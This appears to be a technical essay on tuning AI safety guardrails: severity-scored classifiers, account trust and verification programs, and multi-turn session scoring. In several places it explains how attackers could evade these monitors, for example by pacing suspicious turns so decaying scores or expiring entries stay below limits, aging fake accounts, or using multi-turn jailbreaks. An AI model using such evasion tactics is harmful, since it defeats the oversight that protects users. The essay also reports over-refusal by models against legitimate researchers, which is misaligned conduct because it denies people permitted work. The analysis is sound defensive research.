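FlexBench contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-reply pairs, all in English. Each has one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. A vague, probing question is typically moderate, a request for specific steps is high, and a request for a complete guide is extreme. FlexGuard gives each text a category and a score from 0 to 100, with 20 points for each tier. FlexBench uses three different cutoffs between safe and unsafe.

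| Regime | Tiers allowed | Tiers flagged | FlexGuard's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Benign | Low to extreme | 20 |
| Moderate | Benign and low | Moderate to extreme | 40 |
| Loose | Benign to moderate | High and extreme | 60 |

A homework helper with a threshold of 20 would block a message that scores 45, as would a general assistant with a threshold of 40, but a tool for novelists with a threshold of 60 would allow it. An operator with some labelled examples can instead try every threshold on them and keep the one with the highest F1.

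To train FlexGuard, Ding and colleagues needed graded scores, but most public datasets label text only as safe or unsafe. They had a language model score each example against a detailed rubric, then moved each score *r*′ into a range that agreed with the dataset's own label:

*r* = *a* + (*r*′/100)(*b* − *a*).

The range from *a* to *b* is 0 to 40 for text the dataset labels safe and 40 to 100 for text it labels unsafe. A score of 70 therefore becomes 28 for safe text and 82 for unsafe text. A threshold of 40 separates safe from unsafe text roughly as the original datasets do, which may be why it works well as a default.

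They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on these scores and the reasons for them, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The model gained or lost one point for the category and up to two for the score, depending on how close the score was. The graded scores made the most difference. The same base model trained only on safe and unsafe labels had an average F1 of 64.3% on FlexBench prompts. Training on the graded scores raised this to 77.9%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 81.8%.

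### Why moving the threshold was not enough

Ding and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each existing guardrail in each regime. The table shows F1 on prompts, and its last row is a simple calculation for comparison.

| Guardrail | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, thresholds tuned on examples | 84.0% | 83.1% | 78.3% |
| FlexGuard, thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 | 80.6% | 83.6% | 76.6% |
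| Doubao-1.8, prompted with each regime's rules | 78.1% | 79.9% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, thresholds tuned | 83.0% | 75.2% | 67.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, thresholds tuned | 66.7% | 54.0% | 56.6% |
| Flagging every prompt | 66.7% | 54.5% | 40.0% |

Qwen3Guard's F1 fell by 16 points between the strict and loose regimes, a relative drop of 19.2%. The model had learned to separate safe text from unsafe text, and its confidence that a text is unsafe is a poor measure of severity. For example, a blunt insult can be clearly unsafe but do little harm.

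However, part of the drop occurs because F1 falls as harmful prompts become rarer. Half the prompts count as harmful in the strict regime, but only a quarter do in the loose one. A guardrail that caught 83% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 17% of harmless ones in both regimes would have an F1 of 83% in the strict regime and 71% in the loose one. FlexGuard's F1 fell only 6 points with the same change in the mix, so the comparison still favours FlexGuard.

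The older guardrails were also imperfectly tuned. In the moderate regime for replies, WildGuard scored 54.5% with its tuned threshold, the same as flagging everything would score, while its ordinary verdicts scored 77.5%. A better search would have avoided that threshold, so the comparison understates what an operator could achieve by adjusting an ordinary guardrail, at least in WildGuard's case.

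FlexGuard's severity scores depend on the accuracy of the language model judgements behind them. The model that supplied those judgements agreed with human annotators on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of replies, and rescaling raised agreement by about two points. Its scores mostly rose with the severity that people assigned (rank correlation above 0.8), so many of the disagreements are probably between neighbouring tiers. Even a one-tier disagreement changes the verdict if the threshold falls between the two tiers.

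FlexGuard also had an advantage on FlexBench because it trained on a similar rubric. On public benchmarks with their original labels, its average F1 was 84.0% on prompts, slightly below BingoGuard's 84.4%, and 88.3% on replies, slightly above the best rival's 87.6%. FlexGuard writes out its analysis before the score, which adds delay. An operator with one product and one stable standard has little reason to switch to it. It makes more sense for a company that would otherwise have to train a separate guardrail for each of several products.

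### Adjusting for the user with Bayes' rule

A FlexGuard score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm. It describes how severe the content is, so it can express a product's policy but not how likely a particular user is to misuse the answer. That requires a base rate for the user's group, *π*, and a likelihood ratio, *Λ*, which is how many times more common such a request is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the request is harmful are

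*p* / (1 − *p*) = *Λ* · *π* / (1 − *π*).

Under the cost rule, the system should block when these odds exceed *C*<sub>FP</sub>/*C*<sub>FN</sub>, so it should block when

*Λ* > (*C*<sub>FP</sub> / *C*<sub>FN</sub>) · (1 − *π*) / *π*.

The table assumes that a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block. The last column gives the threshold for a guardrail calibrated on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, whose score is *Λ*/(1 + *Λ*).

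| Harmful requests in the user's group | Evidence needed to block (*Λ*) | Threshold on the raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 to 1 | 0.990 |
| 1 in a million | 10,101 to 1 | 0.9999 |

The raw score threshold differs by group, but the threshold on the probability of harm is 1% in every row. An operator who adjusts the score threshold this way applies one standard to everyone and uses more information to apply it.

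How harmful each kind of error is can also change with the user and the request. If missing a harmful request were a million times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, a likelihood ratio of about 1 would be enough to block, even in the group where one request in a million is harmful. This is a good reason to apply a few prohibitions to everyone, however trusted.

Knowing a user's job can matter even if people in that job are no more honest than anyone else, because the job can affect how often harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Adjusting only the base rate does not account for this. Suppose that half of all harmful cybersecurity requests ask for a working exploit, and that 0.1% of the public's harmless requests do too. The likelihood ratio is 500, well over the 101 needed to block at a base rate of one in 10,000, so the system blocks the request. Among penetration testers, perhaps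 20% of harmless requests ask for exploits. The ratio is then only 2.5, so the system should allow the request at the same base rate.

A job the user only states in the chat is much weaker evidence. Suppose that 60% of honest testers mention their job when they ask for an exploit, and that 50% of attackers falsely claim the same job. The claim then makes harm only slightly less likely, raising the evidence needed from 101 to about 121. An outside check that admits 95% of honest applicants and 5% of attackers would raise the evidence needed from 101 to about 1,900. If word spreads that claiming the job works, more attackers will do it, and the claim may lose even its small value.

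An admission of bad intent is different, because few harmless users have a reason to make one. Operators can therefore reasonably give a stated harmful purpose much more weight than a stated good one. (Fiction is an exception, since a character may announce a crime that the writer has no wish to commit.)

The base rate is the least certain of these numbers. An operator would have to examine about three million of a group's requests, and find none harmful, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million are harmful. Few companies can do that for each group of users, so the 10,101 in the table is more useful as an illustration than as a setting. A cautious operator would assume a higher base rate until it has enough evidence for a lower one.

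### Trust and risk signals on ordinary accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to adjust their safeguards to the user's account. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* that it is working to reduce wrongful blocks on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals". It doesn't list the signals or explain how much difference they make.

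OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to users it considers higher risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, announced that accounts "assessed as higher risk" would get refusals on a broader range of cybersecurity requests. The company also gave its monitoring systems more context for these users, so that they can catch abuse they would otherwise miss. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra itself to move its refusal boundary for these users. This has the same purpose as lowering a guardrail's threshold, but the adjustment takes place in the base model.

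Neither announcement explains how OpenAI assesses an account, how long the assessment lasts or whether OpenAI tells the user about it. Some secrecy is justified, because attackers would imitate any behaviour that OpenAI publicly listed as trustworthy. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the signals predict misuse, and a user who doesn't know about a high-risk label cannot contest it.

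Using an account's past flags to set its threshold is risky because false positives tend to fall on the same users. If the system lowers the threshold for an account it has wrongly flagged, it produces more false positives, which appear to be further evidence against the account. Operators can avoid this loop by counting only flags that a reviewer has confirmed.

### Verification programs

The better-documented adjustments are for users who apply for them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026.

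| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, reviewed with the US government |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
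| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual has to show a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access also requires evidence of the work. An in-house team can offer certificates, public research or a redacted test report, along with proof of the organisation's security program. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. These requirements make sense in Bayesian terms, because an attacker can easily claim a job title but would struggle to get into a registry of accredited testers.

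Every level still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The program also leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards unchanged. A person's record in security work is little evidence of what they would do with a pathogen, so it makes sense to lower the estimated risk only in the field Anthropic has verified.

Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but it redirects life sciences research questions to a less capable model. Verified scientists can get answers from Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic announced the models in September, it had enrolled only the program's first participants.

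OpenAI's equivalent for cybersecurity, Daybreak, has two levels of trusted access. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and Red is for advanced testing and vulnerability research. According to OpenAI's help page, the approval needed for reduced refusals depends on the model. Blue is enough on GPT-6 Sol. On GPT-6 Astra, Blue is enough only if the organisation also has Red approval, and on GPT-6.2 Astra the request itself must use Red. OpenAI considers Astra capable of finding and exploiting new flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. A harmful request that gets past the guardrail could therefore do more damage than on a weaker model, so it is reasonable to require stronger proof that the user can be trusted.

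OpenAI initially gave a small group of testers full access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies from OpenAI's trusted access program, but that OpenAI declined to name them. At the time, OpenAI planned to extend access through Blue, but most Blue users still have standard safeguards on Astra.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and in the Codex app each user has to switch it on before making a request. This limits the damage if an approved employee uses the same account for ordinary work and pastes in a malicious document.

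### When a looser guardrail changes little

Relaxing the guardrail may not help a trusted user if the underlying model still refuses. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits and bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its system-level guardrails on, and only 2.0% with Blue access, which removed those guardrails. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0% with Red access.

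OpenAI chose requests that its general model tends to refuse, so the test isn't a measure of how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work. It still shows that an operator should test what trusted users can complete with the guardrail and the base model together. If OpenAI had looked only at the guardrail's flag rate, it might have concluded that Blue users had all the access they needed.

The companies disclose much less about the guardrails. Anthropic says its program "adjusts the safeguards" at each level, which could mean a higher threshold, a different classifier or no classifier for some kinds of request. Neither company's program pages list thresholds, false-positive rates or miss rates by level. Outsiders can see who qualifies and which work is allowed, but can't tell how much harmful content an approved account could get.

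### Stolen and rented accounts

A verified account is valuable to an attacker because the guardrail applies a looser threshold to it. Suppose that one trusted account in 1,000 is stolen, that half of the thief's requests are harmful, and that everyone sends the same number of requests. Even if legitimate users send no harmful requests, one request in 2,000 from the trusted group is harmful, five times the rate of one in 10,000 assumed for the public. If missed harmful requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones are weighted the same for both groups, the system should block a trusted user's request on evidence of about 20 to 1, compared with 101 to 1 for everyone else.

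Account security is therefore part of setting the threshold. Anthropic currently requires those with Defense Access to use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop allowing long-lived keys. Organisations with Red Team Access also need company-controlled devices, background checks and limits on outgoing network traffic. OpenAI made hardware security keys compulsory for individual Daybreak accounts in September.

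These measures don't stop an approved customer from knowingly giving others access. Both companies ban this without their approval. Anthropic, for example, can approve a security firm to use Claude for clients if the firm's staff review the results and the clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. This keeps a verified person between the model and an unknown client, but the firm can still misjudge the client.

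Account age and a clean history are easier to fake than professional credentials. Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models' capabilities have used thousands of fake accounts. An attacker with that many could let them age and use them only for harmless requests until they looked trustworthy. These signals can therefore support small adjustments to the threshold, but they should not unlock high-risk help.

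### Privacy and unequal treatment

Identity checks create a sensitive record. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie, while Anthropic decides how the data may be used and how long to keep it. This keeps the documents off Anthropic's systems, but users have to trust two companies instead of one. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried about other uses of their data, although Anthropic denied there were any.

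Monitoring also usually requires keeping conversations. When Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let eligible customers use the model without retention while it prepared a system to store the data on infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic's cyber program still requires retention unless an organisation has an exemption.

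A guardrail can score one exchange without keeping it, but an operator can't investigate a pattern across weeks of exchanges if it has deleted them. Storing exchanges under the customer's control is a promising compromise for large companies. By default, though, the customer also does any human review, which is less useful if the customer is misusing the model.

Strict defaults burden people who cannot or will not verify themselves. At Fable 5's launch, the evaluation company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. When it counted refusals as failures, the model's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Anthropic has since made its classifiers much more precise, but the result suggests how much capability an unverified user can lose. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders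 also faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

Verification does not always keep safeguards from obstructing legitimate researchers. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered a plan for verified principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions, but Fable models continued to block their professional biology questions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is only for select institutions with OpenAI service agreements, and OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for other researchers.

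Independent researchers are at a disadvantage in cybersecurity too, since they cannot apply for either company's red-team level. Anthropic does let a small testing firm without major accreditations qualify if it has a year-old business registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed an organisation's legal environment among the reasons for refusing access, because a government might compel the organisation to hand over what it had obtained. That risk may be real, but researchers in such countries cannot remove it by being careful.

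The same objection applies to any statistical sorting of users. If one in 100 requests from a group is harmful, the people who send the other 99 face a stricter guardrail because of what others have done. An operator should not treat nationality or language like a confirmed history of misuse, even if they predict harm equally well and Bayes' rule would therefore give them equal weight. Signals based on a person's own confirmed conduct, or on credentials they chose to present, are easier to justify and to correct. An operator should also compare false-positive rates between groups of users, because other signals can act as proxies for nationality.

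Most products can avoid much of this by setting thresholds for the whole product. The online pharmacy, for instance, doesn't need to see passports to answer questions about side effects. If it also supplies care homes, it could give their nurses a higher threshold for questions about maximum doses, since it already knows who these customers are. The guardrail would need only a yes-or-no marker for a care-home account, not names or patient records. The threshold for requests to alter a prescription should stay the same, because a nurse has no more legitimate need to do that than anyone else.

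## Adjusting the threshold as a conversation unfolds

A threshold that suits the product and the user can still miss harm that builds up over several messages. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant what a valid prescription for a strong painkiller looks like, then how staff check the doctor's signature, then what quantity would make them phone the surgery. Each question has an ordinary explanation, but the answers together would help someone forge a prescription. A guardrail that checks each turn (a message and its reply) separately does not assess the answers together.

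Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this conversational risk accumulation. They define it using *g*(*t*<sub>*i*</sub>), the risk score of turn *i* judged alone, and *G*(*t*<sub>*i*</sub> | *S*<sub>1…*i*−1</sub>), its score in light of the earlier turns. Risk has accumulated if the conversation as a whole violates the policy and, for some scoring function *G*,

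max<sub>*i*</sub> *g*(*t*<sub>*i*</sub>) < *τ* and max<sub>*i*</sub> *G*(*t*<sub>*i*</sub> | *S*<sub>1…*i*−1</sub>) ≥ *θ*.

In this kind of failure, every turn scores below the per-turn limit *τ*, but a score *G* that accounts for the conversation history reaches the session limit *θ*. The definition requires only that some such *G* exists, so even a function that flags every conversation would qualify. The definition therefore doesn't imply that anyone can detect these failures at an acceptable false-positive rate.

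### A running score that fades

The simplest session risk, or score for a whole conversation, adds up the scores of the turns and lets old ones fade:

*R*<sub>*t*</sub> = 0.8 *R*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *s*<sub>*t*</sub>.

Here *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the score of turn *t*, and the total starts at zero. Suppose the system flags a conversation when the total reaches 1.0.

| Score of every turn | Total after turn 1 | After turn 5 | After turn 14 | Flagged |
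|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.01 | Already flagged | Turn 5 |
| 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 1.00 | Turn 14 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.96 | Never |

If every turn scores *s*, the total approaches *s*/(1 − 0.8), or 5*s*. Turns at 0.20 therefore approach 1.0 without reaching it.

The session limit is fixed, but the threshold for each turn changes because the system flags turn *t* when *s*<sub>*t*</sub> ≥ 1 − 0.8 *R*<sub>*t*−1</sub>. After four turns that each score 0.3, the threshold for the next turn has fallen to 0.29.

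Without fading, almost any conversation would eventually cross the limit. Even if each turn scored only 0.02, the total would reach the limit after 50 turns. But fading also gives an attacker an easy way to stay under the limit. If the pharmacy customer follows every question that scores 0.3 with a harmless one that scores zero, the total always stays below 0.84.

### Why long technical conversations get flagged

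Suppose a network engineer spends an afternoon asking about firewalls, and each question scores 0.21 because it contains words such as "exploit" or "payload". The running score flags the engineer at turn 14. In long conversations, the session limit of 1.0 effectively limits the average score per turn to 0.2, which is far stricter than an operator would choose for a single message.

Scores like these are common in technical work. *THRD* (Ma, Xu et al., 2026) found that most of its own guardrail's wrongful refusals came from single words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a process.

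More fundamentally, adding scores treats each turn as new evidence. Suppose a firewall question is 1.5 times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. Twelve independent pieces of evidence of that strength would multiply to about 130 to 1, enough to block a member of the public under the cost rule used earlier. But the engineer asks all twelve questions because they work on firewalls, so the combined evidence may be little stronger than 1.5 to 1.

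Random variation adds to the false positives. Suppose harmless turns score 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and vary independently. The running score then settles around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so the limit is two standard deviations above the average. If the running score is roughly normally distributed, it exceeds the limit on about 2.3% of turns. A 100-turn conversation would have two or three such turns on average, and one is enough for a flag.

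A method from industrial quality control offers a partial fix. Cumulative-sum detection, or CUSUM, adds only the amount by which each observation exceeds its normal level *k*:

*R*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *R*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *s*<sub>*t*</sub> − *k*).

If a network-support product sets *k* at 0.21, the engineer's total stays at zero, but detection is slower because it now takes 12 turns at 0.3 to reach 1.0 instead of five. This method suits a specialised product better than a general assistant, which serves both cooks and engineers and can't use the cook's normal level for the engineer.

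Averaging the turns' scores would also protect the engineer, but it would ignore persistence. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, notes that a weighted average of equal scores is that same score, however long the conversation. Twenty turns at 0.5 average 0.5 and never reach a threshold of 0.7. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tested a rolling average of a guardrail's last ten scores, with an alarm after three threshold crossings in a row. This rule produced no additional successful interceptions with either of two guardrails, although a better-calibrated one might have.

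Corll's alternative starts with the highest turn score and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that look suspicious. It adds more for different kinds of suspicious phrase, rising scores and repeated requests. A conversation of four turns that each score 0.5 therefore scores 0.95, and the system blocks the request. The turn scores come from a list of suspicious phrases, so scoring doesn't require a language model.

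This caught 534 of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations. Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from phrases in known jailbreaks, which makes them easier for a phrase list to catch. The result also depends on the constants. Changing 0.45 to 0.375 lowered the catch rate from 90.8% to 77.4%, because a persistent attack using one of the weaker patterns then scored 0.675, just under the limit. Very short conversations are another weakness. Under the formula, a conversation whose only message matches a 0.3 pattern scores 0.75 and gets no answer. The test contained only longer conversations, so it didn't measure this problem.

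Corll's method caught nothing in two outside collections of attacks that used innocuous language throughout. No formula for combining turn scores could have fixed this, because no single turn registered any risk. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example of the same problem. A user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later asks about cutting salad vegetables on it, without saying whether it has been washed. Both turns would score about zero, and so would their sum. To detect the danger, a guardrail has to assess the later turn in light of the earlier one.

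### Measuring where a conversation is heading

Mishra and colleagues try to do this cheaply, by calculating three signals from the history.

**Semantic drift** measures how far the conversation has moved from the user's opening purpose. Software converts that purpose and a summary of the conversation so far into two lists of numbers that represent their meanings. Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is zero if the topic has not changed.

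**Information accumulation** scores how much the assistant has revealed about each person, organisation or place, giving more weight to sensitive facts. The score rises faster as a profile nears completion. If a person's profile has six equally sensitive entries, revealing three gives a score of 0.125, and revealing all six gives 1.

**The compliance gradient** measures whether the base model is refusing less often than it did a few turns ago. It needs a full window of turns, six by default, before it can detect a decline. That may be too late, since the attacks in Ma and colleagues' main test lasted at most seven turns. Mishra and colleagues also identify refusals with a keyword list, and its labels agreed with Llama Guard 3's on only 11.5% of 200 test turns.

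The researchers rescaled the signals and combined them in a weighted sum, with default weights of 0.35 for drift, 0.45 for information and 0.20 for the gradient. They also trained a small neural network of about 52,000 parameters that reads the signals turn by turn, along with features such as reply length.

Their benchmark contains 1,200 artificial conversations with eight user turns each. In the harmful half, the user splits a forbidden request into fragments, wears down the assistant's refusals or collects facts about a person. Each harmful conversation is paired with a harmless one on the same topic, so a scorer can't tell them apart by length or topic. They later reworded the templates to measure how much a scorer depends on exact phrases, and tested the scorers on attacks written by people.

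The table gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Scorer | Original benchmark | Reworded benchmark | Human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of signals | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.063 |
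| Trained network | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| Trained network, discouraged from learning attack types | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| GPT-4o mini, full transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | Not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, full transcript | Not reported | 0.996 (expanded version) | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, full transcript | Not reported | 0.992 (expanded version) | 0.997 |

The weighted sum was barely better than chance on the original benchmark. With its threshold set to catch 90% of harmful conversations, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless twins. It did well on fragments and worn-down refusals, but it scored most of the harmful fact-collecting conversations lower than their harmless twins. Those twins discussed people such as Marie Curie, and the software recognised famous names more easily than the invented ones in the harmful conversations.

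The trained network had partly memorised the benchmark's templates. At a 90% catch rate, it flagged 0.8% of harmless twins on the original benchmark but 42.5% on the reworded one. It also generalised poorly to unfamiliar kinds of attack. When Mishra and colleagues left fact-collecting out of the training data, the network scored every harmless conversation of that type as riskier than every harmful one.

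The network's AUROC of 0.919 on human-written attacks is more encouraging, because it was trained only on artificial ones. But AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, and an operator has to choose one. At the threshold carried over from the benchmark, the network caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. The attacks and the harmless chats also came from different collections, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart.

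Qwen3Guard did better, with an AUROC of 0.997, just by reading the whole transcript. However, the paper also reports that it flagged every harmless chat when set to catch 90% of attacks. Both figures cannot be right for the same scores, because a model with that false-positive rate at that setting could have an AUROC of at most 0.95. Qwen3Guard probably ranks these conversations very well, but the paper gives no usable estimate of its false-positive rate.

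The paper's recommended threshold has a similar problem. On the expanded benchmark, the second version of the network flagged all the ordinary chats tested at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. The higher threshold reportedly caught 100% of harmful conversations and the lower one only 90%, which is impossible if both results use the same scores. Even if the result at 0.492 is correct, a shift of 0.016 in the scores of ordinary chats could turn a guardrail with no false positives into one that flags all of them.

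### A dataset that turn counting could solve

Some of the older evidence for session scores is much weaker than it looks. CoSafe, a public dataset, has 750 conversations in which the user escalates gradually and 1,050 for comparison. The escalating conversations all have three user turns and the comparison conversations all have one, so a program that only counts turns gets an AUROC of 1.0.

The weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.9999 on CoSafe, but this fell to 0.083 when Mishra and colleagues compared the same escalating conversations with harmless three-turn chats. The harmless chats moved between topics more freely, so they had more drift than the attacks. In another test, a threshold set on CoSafe flagged all 120 harmless chats.

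Topic drift is a poor reason to intervene in a general assistant, because a person planning dinner may move from recipes to train times to a birthday present, while an attacker may stay on one subject throughout. It makes more sense as a reason in a product with one narrow purpose, such as a homework helper. Before trusting any session score, an operator should compare it with the number of turns alone on the same test.

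### THRD and the price of a low threshold

THRD, Ma and colleagues' guardrail, combines a score for the latest message with a fresh reading of the history. A language model rates the message from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent and whether the last reply may have helped an attacker. These two judgements take effect on the following turn:

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) *H*.

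*R* is the rating of the latest message and *H* is the contribution from the earlier judgements. The history raises the total most when the latest message looks innocent. If *H* is 2, a message rated 1 gets a total of 3, a message rated 3 gets 4, and a message rated 5 stays at 5. The assistant answers under safety constraints if the total is above 2.0 and refuses if it is above 3.5. A message rated 3 would therefore be answered under safety constraints at the start of a conversation, but refused after a suspicious history.

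A penalty also applies when the total has not fallen for three turns in a row. As written, this rule covers equal scores as well as rising ones, so a steady technical conversation could be penalized without becoming riskier.

With a single threshold of 1.0, fewer than 3% of attacks got through, but THRD flagged nearly all benign queries. At 2.0, it flagged fewer than 20% of them. Because 1 is the lowest score on the scale, a threshold there would catch most attacks even if THRD were poor at telling them from benign queries. The first result is therefore weak evidence for Ma and colleagues' conclusion that attacks score high. The result at 2.0 is more informative. A flag rate near 20% would still be high for a consumer product, although a flag at that level leads only to a constrained answer.

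The complete system did better on outright refusals. X-Teaming is an automated attack that adapts over several turns. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, it succeeded on 86.7% of one set of harmful goals without a defence and on 1.6% with THRD. The share of harmless questions refused rose from 16.0% to 18.8%.

The history was important to this result. Without the two judgements about earlier turns and replies, 33.3% of the attacks succeeded. In another test on the same model, shuffling the history raised the success rate only from 0.8% to 1.2%. The guardrail seems to rely more on what people said earlier than on the order in which the conversation escalated.

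Ma and colleagues also stress that THRD first caught more than 70% of X-Teaming attacks at turn 2 or later. That alone doesn't show that THRD needed the conversation history, because a later message may have been plainly harmful by itself. The test without the history judgements is better evidence of whether the history mattered.

The main gap is that the refusal test used single harmless questions, while THRD refuses everything for the rest of a conversation after one high score. If it wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages, each independently, about 40% of harmless 50-message conversations would end in refusals. Operators need to measure false positives on whole conversations, including long ones, before using such a rule.

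### Calibrating the limit on whole conversations

The methods for limiting missed harm also work when each example is a conversation. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) collect harmful conversations and mark the first unsafe reply in each. They then set the session limit so that the system stops enough of them before the user sees that reply. To stop at least a share *γ* of future attacks, the system must stop at least (*n* + 1)*γ* of the *n* examples in time. With 60 examples and a target of 95%, it must stop at least 58.

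The guarantee requires new conversations to resemble the calibration examples, though the turns within a conversation may depend on one another. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, like the weaker of the earlier guarantees for single exchanges. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the limit still held in most cases but not all.

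As with single exchanges, a limit on missed attacks doesn't limit false positives. In one test with human-written attacks, the best version of Conf-Guard let 19.8% through when allowed to stop 5% of harmless conversations. That figure rose to 47.2% when the base model was instructed to be more compliant. An operator who wanted to stop 95% of these attacks would have to stop many more harmless conversations.

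### When old signals should expire

It is harder to choose how fast a score should fade when agents use tools. An agent may take ten steps in a few seconds, and a signal that loses a fifth of its weight at each step would by then have lost almost 90% of it. Basing expiry on elapsed time avoids this problem. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for OpenClaw agents that gives each risk entry a limited lifetime and periodically removes expired ones. An administrator sets the lifetime and can choose to keep the entries through a restart.

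PRISM adds to a running risk total when it finds suspicious instructions in a message, a web page or the output of a tool. As the total rises, PRISM first adds a warning to the model's prompt, then blocks high-risk tools, and finally prevents the agent from starting sub-agents. The agent can still do safer work. PRISM keeps separate totals for the conversation with the user and for the agent's session, so that a suspicious web page in one session doesn't restrict an unrelated session that shares the same channel.

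An attacker who knows the lifetime can stay below the threshold by waiting for earlier entries to expire. Suppose each signal adds 0.3, entries expire after 30 minutes, and PRISM blocks high-risk tools at 1.0. Four signals within half an hour trigger the block, but with one signal every 11 minutes, no more than three are ever active and the total never exceeds 0.9. Li acknowledges that protection against gradual escalation depends on the lifetime and the attacker's pace.

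In Li's preliminary test, the full PRISM system blocked 42 of 44 attacks and wrongly flagged 5 of 36 harmless cases. Without its fixed rules about which tools a caller may use, PRISM blocked only 24 attacks. Li plans to test the system without accumulated risk but has not yet done so, so the benefit of the expiring entries is unknown. PRISM also adds risk when the scanner that checks tool output fails, which contributed to blocks on harmless training examples that quoted an attack.

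How quickly a signal should expire depends on what it is evidence of. A strange remark from this morning is weak evidence of what the user wants this afternoon, so suspicion about intent can reasonably fade. But a user who received half of a dangerous procedure at turn 3 still has it at turn 60. Mishra and colleagues suggest letting old disclosures fade to keep long sessions manageable, but acknowledge that a short memory can miss a person mentioned at turn 5 and again at turn 45. For severe harms, it would be safer to keep a short permanent record of what the assistant has disclosed and let only the suspicion expire.

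Even a record kept for the whole conversation is usually lost when the session ends. A user can then split a harmful request across new chats, and only monitoring the whole account can connect the pieces, which reduces users' privacy.

### Keeping a running score or rereading the transcript

| | Running score | Rereading the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Text to process at each turn | The new turn | The whole conversation, unless the guardrail stores its earlier computations |
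| Delay | Roughly constant | Usually grows with the conversation |
| Data to keep between turns | A few numbers | The transcript |
| Possible explanation | Which turns or signals raised the score | Which messages are harmful together, and why |
| Typical miss | Harm made up of turns that score near zero | Connections that the guardrail model is too weak to make |

Rereading a long conversation at every turn takes a lot of computation. If each of 40 turns has 500 tokens, a guardrail that reads each turn once processes 20,000 tokens, while one that rereads everything at every turn processes 410,000. Storing earlier computations, as Qwen3Guard's streaming version does, avoids most of the repetition but uses memory.

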